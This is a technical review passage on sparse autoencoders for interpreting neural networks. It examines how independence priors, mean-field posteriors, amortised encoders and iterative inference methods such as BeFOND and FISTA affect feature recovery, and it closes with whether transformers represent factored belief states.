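Suppose one feature's strengths on two neighbouring tokens are jointly normal with prior variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the analyst observes each strength with independent normal noise of variance 1. With the correct prior, the estimate for the first token is 0.37 times its own reading plus 0.28 times its neighbour's, and the posterior variance is 0.37. With an independent prior, the estimate is half the first token's reading, and the posterior variance is 0.5.

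The independent prior therefore gives a wider distribution for each token than the correct one. Its variance of 0.5 is still accurate for an estimate that ignores the neighbour, because it equals that estimate's actual mean squared error. But if the analyst adds the two strengths and treats their errors as independent, the total has a calculated variance of 1.0, while its actual mean squared error is 1.45. An SAE reports none of these variances, but anyone who put error bars on a feature's average over a document would face this problem.

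### Evidence from language models

Lubana and colleagues measured how activations in two language models change along a text. The activations' intrinsic dimension, a rough proxy for how many features they contain, rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant in artificial data constructed to have the same statistics at every position. The correlations between activations also varied with position, and the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the current activation.

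Part of the 80% would be expected in any case, because 500 vectors span up to 500 dimensions and so explain some of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304-dimensional activations, 500 random directions would explain about 22%. Still, activations in running text are clearly not independent draws from one distribution.

The researchers then built an alternative called temporal feature analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE encodes the rest. The sparsity rule applies only to the novel part, so the prior assumes that the new information, but not the whole activation, is independent across tokens.

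On Gemma-2-2B, this method explained about as much variance as the best standard SAEs (79% on web text for both). Its predictable part captured context better, scoring 0.75 on a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to the slowly changing component of the activations, while standard SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37. In another test, the model read a random walk over a small graph of ordinary words. For four of the nine nodes, replacing the predictable code with another node's code changed the model's next-word predictions as the graph implied, while the same edit with standard SAE codes worked for none.

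These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prior. The attention layer receives earlier tokens and the SAE encoder does not, so the new method would probably represent context better under any prior. The new method's predictable code is also dense, while an SAE can use only a limited number of features. A fairer test would give both methods an encoder that has access to the context and vary only the penalty.

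Lubana and colleagues also prove that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, and those activations vary locally in more dimensions than the SAE has active features, then nearby activations must use different sets of features. They connect this to "feature splitting", where several features divide up what looks like one concept. The proof uses only the limit on active features, so a better prior across tokens would not remove the problem unless it also relaxed that limit.

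The case against independence may be weaker in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method worked well about halfway through the network, but at around 80% of the depth the predictable part no longer dominated. The researchers suggest that a model's later layers discard context it doesn't need to predict the next token. If so, the standard SAE prior could be more suitable there.

The evidence on independence *between features* is less direct. If the number of active features rises with position, any two features will be positively correlated over a whole text, even if they are independent at each position, because both are more likely to be active late in the text. The predictable codes also hint at dependence. They involve about 2,000 features but have an effective rank of only 20 to 30, so these features rise and fall together in a few patterns. However, averaging over earlier tokens would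 produce some of this effect by itself, so the low rank doesn't cleanly measure how features co-occur.

### Evidence from image patches

In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out that shuffling an image's patches doesn't change a standard SAE's loss, as long as each activation keeps its code. The loss therefore doesn't favour a feature that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it. In DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. So the dependence between patches is partly spatial and doesn't come only from their sharing a subject.

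Their replacement prior is a Markov random field, in which each patch depends directly only on its neighbours. The code for patch $a$ is the sum of a smooth part $s_a$ and a local part $r_a$, and the loss gains the penalty

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{(a,b)}\Big(\|s_a - s_b\|^2 - \|r_a - r_b\|^2\Big),$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and $\mu$ sets its strength. The first term favours smooth parts that agree with their neighbours, and the second favours local parts that differ, such as those at edges and small objects. A further term stops the local parts from growing without limit. The penalty is still a sum over features, so it couples patches but leaves the features independent of one another in the prior. The resulting "spatial SAE" is also still a MAP method with a one-pass encoder.

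On artificial data with known features, Mencattini and colleagues report that the spatial SAE recovered features better than the standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. This matches its average win rate of 96% across four types of SAE, each compared 300 times. It won every comparison for TopK and about 85% for ReLU. However, the spatial model received the true smooth and local parts as separate inputs, and the standard SAE did not. In a related set of 159 configurations, a model with these separate inputs but no spatial penalty beat the standard SAE 98% of the time. Adding the penalty made the model more accurate at identifying active features in 79% to 91% of configurations, depending on the penalty's strength. This last comparison is better evidence for the prior because both models received the separate inputs.

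Nobody knows the true parts in the DINOv2 experiments, so Mencattini and colleagues used photographs with labelled regions such as sky and wall. For each label, they found the feature whose active patches best matched the region and scored the match with F1, which penalises both missed and extra patches. They then divided this score by the F1 of a classifier trained on the labels. The results for TopK SAEs are as follows.

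| Model | Active features per patch | Variance explained | Normalised F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Standard | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| Spatial | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| Spatial | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Spatial | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3% |

With 16 active features, the spatial prior raised the match by 8 points but lowered reconstruction by 18 points, with the greatest loss in fine spatial detail. When both SAEs have a reconstruction of about 70%, the gain disappears, and the spatial SAE needs 16 times as many active features as the standard SAE. Lower reconstruction alone does not produce the gain, though, because the standard SAE with eight active features still reached a match of only 58.0%.

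An ablation is evidence that a spatial prior helps features match labelled regions. With the architecture unchanged and an encoder that received only the patch itself, adding the penalty raised the normalised F1 in all 14 matched runs, by a median of 6.5 points, and lowered the variance explained by a median of 5.5 points. But labelled regions are mostly contiguous, so this measure favours the kind of feature that the prior encourages. Smoother codes also aren't necessarily more accurate, because at a penalty 100 times stronger than the chosen one, the codes matched the layout of regions even more closely while the normalised F1 of individual features collapsed.

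### What happens when an SAE gets a posterior

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a variational SAE with the same factorised normal posterior as the usual variational autoencoder. Training draws random feature strengths from this posterior, keeps the largest $K$, and adds a KL penalty when the posterior departs from the prior.

Baker and Li first fixed every variance at 1 and turned off the random draws. The KL divergence between a normal distribution with mean $m_i$ and a prior centred on zero is then proportional to $m_i^2$, apart from a constant, so the variational model reduces to a TopK SAE with a penalty on squared strengths. The variational and TopK programs gave different results at first, but they traced the whole difference to five implementation details, including the initial scale of the dictionary and the form of the encoder's bias.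 Once those details matched, no significant difference remained over 13 training runs of each program. Without matching them, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference to the probabilistic objective.

With learned variances and random draws, the variance explained fell from 90% to 33%, and removing the KL penalty recovered only about 2 points. The noise changed which features were in the top $K$. In one trained model, two passes over the same token selected sets of features whose overlap was 11% of their union, compared with 7% expected by chance. About a quarter of the selected features had a mean strength of zero and were selected only because of the noise.

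JumpReLU selection was more stable, but even the smallest noise tested reduced the variance explained from 92% to 78%, with about 270 active features in both cases. This may be partly because the noise is independent for each feature. Under an exact posterior, errors in competing features tend to cancel in the reconstruction, and a factorised posterior cannot reproduce this cancellation.

All of these experiments used one layer of one small language model. They show that adding noise before a hard selection step works badly, but they don't test whether the learned variances were too narrow.

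A posterior doesn't have to involve random draws. In the on/off model of Vafaii and colleagues, the expected squared reconstruction error has an exact formula,

$$\Big\|x - \sum_i r_i\phi_i\Big\|^2 + \sum_i r_i(1-r_i)\|\phi_i\|^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is on. The second sum is the cost of uncertainty, and factorisation makes it too large when features compete. In the earlier example, with two nearly coinciding features and an activation halfway between them, setting both probabilities to 0.5 gives an expected error of 0.5. The exact posterior has almost the same two probabilities but an expected error of about 0.025, because it almost never has both features on or both off. A factorised posterior can reach 0.025 only by setting one probability to 1 and the other to 0.

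## Can better inference separate features that overlap or occur together?

A standard SAE encoder scores each feature with one weighted sum of the activation. When feature directions overlap, no choice of weights makes that score right for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) calls the resulting loss the amortisation gap. It is the difference between the best code (the set of feature strengths) that such an encoder can produce and the best code that optimising separately for each activation would find. The gap can exist without any mean-field approximation, and closing it does not restore the correlations between features.

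### Why one weighted sum is not enough

Suppose a two-dimensional activation $(x_1, x_2)$ stores three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, with the first feature's direction along the first axis. At most two features are active at a time, always with positive strength. If the second feature is also active, the first one's strength is $x_1 + x_2/\sqrt3$. If the third is active instead, the first one's strength is $x_1 - x_2/\sqrt3$. Each formula is a weighted sum, but the encoder has only one set of weights for the first feature, so it cannot switch between the two formulas.

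O'Neill and colleagues prove that the gap exists whenever features outnumber dimensions and two or more features can be active together, even if there are enough dimensions for other methods to recover the code exactly. The limit applies to single-layer encoders, not to all one-pass inference. In small simulations, encoders with more layers became better than the SAE encoder at predicting known codes. They also gave more interpretable features on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

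Vafaii and colleagues extend the result from codes to probabilities. In their on/off model with two features and noise variance 1, the log odds of the first feature change with the activation as

$$\nabla_x \operatorname{logit} p(z_1{=}1 \mid x) = \phi_1 - \big[\,p(z_2{=}1 \mid z_1{=}0, x) - p(z_2{=}1 \mid z_1{=}1, x)\,\big]\,\phi_2.$$

The bracket measures how much belief in the second feature would fall if we learned that the first was on. If the probability depended only on a single weighted sum $w \cdot x$, this gradient would lie along $w$ for every activation. But the bracket varies with $x$, so the gradient changes direction unless $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are perpendicular or parallel.

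The weight of one piece of evidence depends on the rest. In a numerical version of the wet lawn, rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's only. The noise has standard deviation 1.05, and each cause has prior probability 0.1. When the lawn reads 2 and the roof reads 1.5, the formula implies that a small increase in roof wetness counts against the sprinkler about 0.95 times as strongly as the same increase in lawn wetness counts for it. When the lawn reads 4 and the roof reads 3, rain is almost certain, so the ratio drops to 0.04. An encoder has to use one ratio for all readings, and the best encoder that Vafaii and colleagues could fit uses 0.36.

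| Probability that the sprinkler is on (lawn reads 2) | Roof reads 1.5 | Roof reads 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Best mean-field posterior | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Best single-sum encoder | 0.139 | 0.064 |

The KL divergence from the exact posterior, averaged over all readings, is 0.009 for mean-field and 0.022 for the encoder. Mean-field is too confident that the sprinkler is off, as expected, but in this example its error is smaller than the encoder's.

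The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, among others, but not TopK SAEs, because whether a TopK feature is active depends on the scores of all the other features.

### How BeFOND infers features

BeFOND, the method that Vafaii and colleagues propose, has no encoder. For each activation it starts from the prior probability of every feature and revises all the probabilities together over several steps. The quantity it lowers is the free energy,

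$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\big\|x - \textstyle\sum_i r_i\phi_i\big\|^2 + \sum_i r_i(1-r_i)\|\phi_i\|^2\Big] + \beta\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(r_i \,\|\, \pi_i),$$

where $r_i$ and $\pi_i$ are the current and prior probabilities that feature $i$ is on. The bracket is the expected reconstruction error from the previous section, and the last term penalises departures from the prior, with $\beta = 1$ in the standard ELBO.

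Write $u_i$ for the log odds of $r_i$ and $W_{ij}$ for $\phi_i\cdot\phi_j/\sigma^2$. The log odds then change at the rate

$$\dot u_i = \frac{\phi_i\cdot x}{\sigma^2} - \tfrac12 W_{ii} - \sum_{j\neq i} W_{ij}\,r_j - \beta\,(u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term measures how well the activation matches the feature's direction, and the second corrects for the feature's size. In the third term, which is recurrent, every feature that is probably on lowers the log odds of the features whose directions overlap positively with its own. The last term pulls the log odds back towards a reference value, which is initially the prior.

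With $\beta = 1$ and the reference held at the prior, the log odds stop changing when they satisfy the ordinary mean-field equations. The recurrent term corresponds to $-19r_2$ in the earlier example with two nearly coinciding features, so BeFOND performs explaining away in the same way as other mean-field methods. Its posterior is still a product of independent factors.

BeFOND differs by following the natural gradient of the objective, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution. Ordinary gradient descent on the log odds multiplies each change by $r_i(1-r_i)$, so the probability of a feature that starts at 0.001 barely changes even when the evidence for it is strong. The natural gradient cancels this factor.

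Vafaii and colleagues prove that if the coupling is weak enough, this process with a fixed prior converges to the best factorised posterior and achieves a lower average KL divergence than any single-sum encoder. For a dictionary with more features than dimensions, all of equal length, the coupling is weak enough only if that length is less than two noise standard deviations. A feature at that limit is hard to detect even in isolation, since the best possible guess would be wrong on about 16% of tokens if the feature were on half the time. Beyond the limit, the objective can have several local optima, one for each rival explanation. The features in the nearly coinciding example were about 4.5 standard deviations long.

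In the benchmark runs, BeFOND also replaces the reference with the current belief after each step, then uses the same activation again in the next step. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ordinary conditioning, because it counts one observation repeatedly. If every step were exact, $T$ steps would raise the likelihood to the power $T/\beta$. With the 10 steps and $\beta = 1.5$ of the largest language-model runs, an explanation whose correct posterior probability was 60%, against a single rival with the same prior probability, would get 94%. The values of $r_i$ would therefore be overconfident even without the factorisation. The benchmarks do not penalise this, since they treat a feature as active when $r_i$ is above 0.5 and ignore it otherwise.

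The dictionary update follows the same principle. Under ordinary gradient descent, the average correction to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, so a feature that is on for 0.05% of inputs improves 800 times more slowly than one that is on for 40%. The natural gradient removes this difference in speed when the average prior and posterior statistics match. Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, removes only part of it. In a simplified analysis, the slowest direction would still take at least 28 times as long as the fastest.

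### Recovery as overlap grows

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generates artificial activations from known feature directions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features. Vafaii and colleagues gave each method 4,096 latents for 16,384 true features and reduced the number of dimensions, which forces the directions to overlap more. They scored each dictionary by how well its directions aligned with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The scores below are averages over three runs.

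| Dimensions | BeFOND | Matching pursuit | JumpReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE | Mean-field with Adam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,536 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 768 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 384 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Matching pursuit picks one feature at a time and subtracts what that feature explains before picking the next. BatchTopK is a TopK SAE that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of activations instead of for each one. The last column shows a mean-field method that also infers features iteratively but learns its dictionary with Adam.

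At 256 dimensions, the scores of the encoder-based SAEs fell to between 0.49 and 0.58, while matching pursuit stayed at 0.68. The mean-field baseline fell to 0.47, with about 40% of its latents dead. Heavy overlap is a problem for single-pass encoders, but iterative inference alone did not avoid it.

In an ablation of the recurrent term at 256 dimensions, BeFOND scored 0.28 without any interaction between features, and adding the suppressive interactions raised this to 0.69. With only the interactions that let features support each other, the score stayed at 0.28 and almost every latent was active. These are single runs, but the difference is large. It probably overstates the advantage over an SAE, because BeFOND without the recurrent term scores each feature along its own dictionary direction, whereas a trained encoder can choose other weights that partly avoid the interference. The encoder-based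 SAEs did much better than 0.28 at the same overlap.

BeFOND scored 0.90 with 16,384 latents for the 16,384 features, in 768 dimensions. The JumpReLU SAE scored 0.48, and about half of its latents were dead. But when Vafaii and colleagues retuned the baselines' sparsity and retrained them with measures to prevent dead latents, JumpReLU rose to 0.86, Matryoshka (an SAE with nested dictionaries) from 0.59 to 0.84, and BatchTopK from 0.53 to 0.81. These changes closed 76% to 91% of the gap to BeFOND, with encoders that were still single weighted sums. BeFOND kept a clearer lead on rare features. It detected when the least common quarter of features were active with an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the best retrained SAE.

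Much of BeFOND's performance comes from its learning rule. With natural gradients for both inference and learning, it reached a score of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. A version with the same kind of inference but ordinary gradients for the dictionary had not reached 0.50 after 100,000 updates. Vafaii and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, so the comparison is between whole training setups, but the difference is hard to attribute to inference.

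### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the tests on Gemma-2-2B measure usefulness instead. Single-feature probing measures how accurately one feature can detect a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. RAVEL measures how well editing features changes one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, while leaving its other attributes alone. All the methods below used 524,288 latents and were trained on the same 50 million tokens.

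| Method | RAVEL | One-feature accuracy | Five-feature accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeFOND | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.817 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.786 |

BeFOND has a substantial advantage on RAVEL, where it scored highest at every dictionary size tested. In probing, its advantage is 1.5 percentage points with one feature and nearly disappears with five, so the encoder-based SAEs apparently contain about as much information on these concepts but spread it over more features. In the part of training that Vafaii and colleagues timed, BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK.

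BeFOND also matched the probing accuracy of a published JumpReLU SAE after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the published SAE. The comparison somewhat favors BeFOND because it received activations that had been whitened (rescaled to have equal variance in every direction) using statistics from 500 million tokens.

BeFOND and the mean-field baseline both use a factorised posterior, so BeFOND's lead of 0.142 on RAVEL must come from the learning rule, the moving reference or other details of training, not from representing dependence between features. The baseline came last on all three measures, so mean-field inference by itself did not beat a single-pass encoder. Vafaii and colleagues leave pairwise terms in the posterior to future work, so these results don't show how much a method would gain by representing correlations between features.

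Probing accuracy peaked within the first few inference steps, while RAVEL scores generally kept improving with more steps. Repeated inference therefore seems to help with interventions, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of explaining away from the effect of counting the same evidence repeatedly. Earlier results with iterative methods were also mixed. In their review, Vafaii and colleagues mention that matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations better than encoder-based ones but did worse at probing.

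### Better inference on a fixed dictionary

Because BeFOND changes inference and learning together, it cannot show which of them limits an ordinary SAE. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They simulated noise-free activations with known features, ten of them active at a time, and trained several types of SAE. They then kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that finds the MAP estimate of the feature strengths for each activation. Their recovery score measures how closely the inferred strengths track the true ones.

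Most SAEs scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, and replacing the encoder with FISTA made little difference. When given the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on combinations of features like those in training, even with 10,000 features. A classifier using this output was also about 97% accurate on combinations excluded from the training data. The SAEs scored low because many of the directions in their dictionaries were wrong.

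Two points weaken the claim that inference does not matter. First, the main FISTA runs used a penalty 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs. With the best penalty and 5,000 features, FISTA raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4, a real gain but still far from the score with the true dictionary. Second, FISTA scored about 0.87 with 100 features when it used the dictionary learned by TopK, which was good (its average cosine to the true directions was 0.93). TopK's own encoder levelled off at around 0.4 in another experiment with 100 features. Better inference therefore appears to help a lot once the dictionary is nearly right.

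The swap also happened after training, so it does not test whether better inference *during* training would produce a better dictionary. Two results suggest that it would. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also alternated FISTA with dictionary updates, and with 100 features the learned directions had cosine similarities above 0.9 with the true ones, while most SAEs did worse. In BeFOND's ablation, removing the recurrent term damaged the dictionary itself.

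With 5,000 features, the alternating method also failed, reaching an average cosine of only about 0.25. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. Their simulation may exaggerate this problem, because the training set contained only 5,000 activations, so each feature was active about ten times. With 100 features and equally few examples of each, the same method scored about 0.5, and ten times as much data raised this to 0.98. But a shortage of data does not explain the SAEs' poor results, because with 100 features they stayed below 0.5 even after training on 100,000 activations.

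In the earlier calculation with normal priors and twice as many features as dimensions, the strengths kept at least half of their prior variance on average. Sparsity can leave much less uncertainty when the true dictionary is known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery became reliable at about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions, where $m$ is the number of features and $k$ the number active at once. For a million features with 100 active, that is about 1,800 dimensions, fewer than Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. When a point estimate is almost always right, little uncertainty about the strengths remains, so a mean-field approximation has little to understate. The larger uncertainty is then about the dictionary, and neither a point estimate nor a mean-field posterior over strengths includes it.

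Real activations are less favourable than this simulation, which had no noise and used randomly chosen directions. Published dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained, and some pairs of features may overlap far more than random directions do. The available test on Gemma-2-2B shows only a small benefit. Classifiers trained on all the feature strengths averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text-classification datasets when the alternating method inferred the strengths, and 94.6% when a TopK SAE did. Classifiers trained directly on the activations averaged 95.6%.

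### When two features share one latent

Better inference cannot help if the dictionary has no separate direction for a feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with fewer latents than true features. If the features are correlated, such an SAE tends to blend them, an effect the paper calls feature hedging.

Their simplest case has two perpendicular features and one latent. Suppose the first feature is on alone for 30% of inputs, both are on for 10%, and the second is never on without the first. Ideally, the latent would represent the first feature and ignore the second. Let $\theta$ be the angle by which its direction tilts towards the second feature. Projecting each input onto that direction reduces the average squared error by

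$$0.3\cos^2\theta + 0.1\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2,$$

which is largest at a tilt of about 17 degrees. If the percentages are reversed, so that the features usually occur together, the best tilt is about 40 degrees and the latent becomes almost an equal blend. The reconstruction loss causes this, because reconstructing both features imperfectly costs less than reconstructing one perfectly and omitting the other.

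Chanin and colleagues found the same blending in trained SAEs with one latent. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not remove it. When the features were positively correlated but could occur separately, a strong enough penalty removed the blending. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's constant vector absorbed some of the second feature.

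With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. So in this toy case correlation alone doesn't cause blending, even though the sparsity penalty amounts to an independent prior. The SAE blends the features only when they are correlated and it has too few latents.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training them, along with copies that had no extra latents. If an old latent had been partly representing a missing feature, its direction should change once that feature has its own latent. They measured how much these changes lay along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. On Gemma-2-2B the effect was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and declined with size, but it had not reached zero at 65,536. Random directions are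 a lenient comparison because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a small positive value is weak evidence of hedging, and the decline with size is more convincing.

Adding latents brings a different problem when one feature implies another. A wide SAE may have a latent for US cities that stays off for New York and Detroit, because separate latents for those cities also include the general "US city" direction. This is called feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it because one active latent is penalized less than two. Better inference on such a dictionary would not turn the general latent back on, even if it handled explaining away perfectly, because the "New York" latent already explains the "US city" part of the activation.

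## Do neural networks themselves treat the world as independent factors?

In the belief case, the network infers the hidden states of whatever process produced the text. Small transformers seem to track the parts of that process separately, at least early in training, and so lose any correlations between them. There is much less reason to think they also underestimate the uncertainty about each part, as a mean-field approximation would.

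### What a next-token predictor has to track

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains belief states using a process that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The hidden state is the position in the cycle, which a predictor starting at an unknown point has to infer. A belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given the tokens so far.

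After reading 0 and then 1, an ideal predictor puts all its probability on the random bit coming next. After reading 1 and then 0, it splits its probability equally between the fixed 0 and the fixed 1. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. The belief state therefore contains more information than the next-token probabilities.

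If $\eta$ is the belief state, written as a row vector, then reading a token $x$ changes it to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of producing $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule combined with one step of the process.

Shai and colleagues first used a process with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from a trained transformer's 64-dimensional activations recovered the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre, so the pattern was not an artefact of fitting.

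A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave identical next-token predictions. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). Recovering these beliefs required activations from all the layers together, since the last layer can discard distinctions that do not affect the next token.

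### Five factors behind one token

In their 2026 experiments, Shai and colleagues built the hidden process from five factors. Each factor produces a sub-token at every step, and the five sub-tokens together determine one of 432 ordinary tokens. Nothing in the training data indicates that tokens have this structure. In the first experiment the factors run independently, so separate beliefs about each factor predict as well as a joint belief over all five.

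The joint form varies in 242 dimensions and the separate form in 10, but some directions carry far more variance than others. A fairer comparison is the number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variance, which is 135 for the joint form and 10 for the separate form. The activations needed about 100 dimensions at the start of training and settled at 11.

The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint form. But networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint form, also used the separate form. Recurrent networks showed a weaker version of the effect, and one with 64 dimensions needed about 16.

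To find where the network represented each factor, the researchers varied one factor's sub-tokens while holding the other four fixed. The five resulting sets of activations needed a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled. The two totals would have been equal if the subspaces were perpendicular, so the subspaces were nearly but not exactly perpendicular. The factors were already separated this way in the token embeddings, the vectors the network starts its computation with.

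The factors don't have to be independent of one another for separate beliefs to be lossless. In another experiment the factors formed a chain, with each one's behaviour depending on the sub-tokens of those before it, and the activations again collapsed to about 10 dimensions. The requirement is that the matrix for each token factorises,

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \cdots \otimes T_5^{(x)},$$

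where $\otimes$ is the tensor product, which combines matrices for the parts into one for the whole. A belief that is a product before the token is then still a product afterwards. The chain satisfies this condition because each token reveals all five sub-tokens, including the ones that influence later factors.

These tokens are unusually favourable evidence because they give separate information about every factor. A wet lawn, by contrast, reflects the combined effect of rain and a sprinkler, so learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on. A harder test would use evidence that itself creates correlations between the factors.

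### A token that may be noise

In this example, two factors are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. One token reports both values, but with probability 0.2 a noisy channel replaces it with one of the four possible tokens, chosen at random. The observer reads (1,1). A replacement token can also be (1,1), so this reading has probability 0.85 if both factors are 1 and 0.05 otherwise. The exact belief and two factorised approximations are as follows.

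| | Exact | Product of marginals | Mean-field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.872 |
| Only the first is 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.062 |
| Only the second is 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.062 |
| Neither is 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Probability that the first is 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.934 |

The factors are correlated because their reports fail together. If the observer learned that the first factor was 0, the token would have to be noise, and the second factor would have a 50% chance of being 1. The product of marginals would still give it a 90% chance. The error grows quickly with the number of factors. With five such factors, the chance that all five reports are wrong is 0.00625, but the product of marginals gives 0.00001.

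Shai and colleagues put their five-factor tokens through a channel of this kind, with noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though keeping separate beliefs about each factor now lost information. With noise up to 5%, they stayed close to 10 dimensions. With more noise, they slowly expanded into more dimensions as the network's predictions improved. Even at 50% noise, the spread of variance across dimensions looked more like that of the separate form than the joint one.

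Shai and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards factoring. They may be right, but the results of the noisy runs could have a simpler explanation. Beliefs about individual factors carry most of the predictive information, so a network that learned the most useful quantities first would pass through the same stage without any preference for independence. The 480-dimensional networks trained without noise are better evidence for a preference, because the two forms predicted equally well in that case.

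Counting dimensions up to 95% of the variance can also miss correlations stored in the remaining 5%, and a network may need only a few dimensions to store them. In the two-factor example, the exact belief is a mixture of two product distributions, with an 80% chance that both reports are right and a 20% chance that all four combinations are equally likely. Representing this mixture takes only one extra number, the probability that the token was noise. With several tokens that could each be noise, the mixture has more parts, but an approximation might still be much smaller than the full joint form.

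### Only half of the mean-field error

The last two columns of the table show different errors. Both lose the correlation, but only mean-field changes the probability of each factor. Its update is

$$\operatorname{logit} r_1 = r_2 \ln\frac{0.85}{0.05} = 2.83\,r_2,$$

and the same with the subscripts exchanged, which gives $r_1 = r_2 \approx 0.934$. Each factor's variance falls from 0.090 to 0.062, a loss of 31%.

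The factored form in the transformer experiments is the product of marginals. Shai and colleagues show that, of all products $q$, it is the closest to the exact belief $p$ as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. Mean-field inference minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ instead. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) makes the same distinction between mean-field and belief propagation, another approximate inference method. The two methods differ in which divergence they minimise, not in how much structure they represent.

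Next-token training gives some reason to expect correct marginals. Its loss is the average negative log probability the network assigned to the actual next token, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ plus a constant when $p$ and $q$ are the true and predicted token probabilities. Suppose the next token revealed both factors exactly, and the network could only predict with a product distribution. The best prediction would use the exact marginals, and its loss would be 0.063 above the lowest possible without that restriction. The mean-field solution's loss would be 0.079 above the same minimum, so training would push the network away from that solution.

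This argument concerns token predictions and does not guarantee correct beliefs about hidden states, which affect the loss only through those predictions. For the noisy channel, Shai and colleagues report how many dimensions the networks used, but not whether the networks' beliefs about each factor matched the exact marginals. The separate form they describe has only half of the mean-field error, and it is not yet known whether the trained networks do too.

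### Lost correlations can damage later beliefs

Even the product of marginals can produce wrong marginals later if the next update starts from it. Suppose the two factors never change and a second token reads (0,0), contradicting the first. The exact belief gives each factor a probability of 0.5 of being 1, since the two tokens are equally reliable. An observer who kept only the marginals after the first token would compute 0.78. The product gave (0,0) a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05 after the first token, so its probability is still too low after the second.

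*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) analyses this procedure, in which an observer updates a product of marginals, discards the new correlations and repeats. Randomness in the process shrinks old errors. If each approximation adds at most $\epsilon$ to the divergence from the exact belief, and each step of the process removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the inherited divergence, the expected divergence never exceeds $\epsilon/\gamma$. In the example nothing changes between tokens, so $\gamma$ is zero and this gives no bound. If each factor instead had a 20% chance of flipping between the tokens, the exact probability would be 0.32 and the approximate one 0.36.

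A transformer can avoid this problem because its attention layers have access to all the earlier tokens, so it can compute each marginal from the whole context instead of relying on a stored product. A recurrent network has only its previous state, so it can't recover any correlation missing from that state. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that transformers perform a parallel and only partial form of Bayesian updating, constrained by their architecture.

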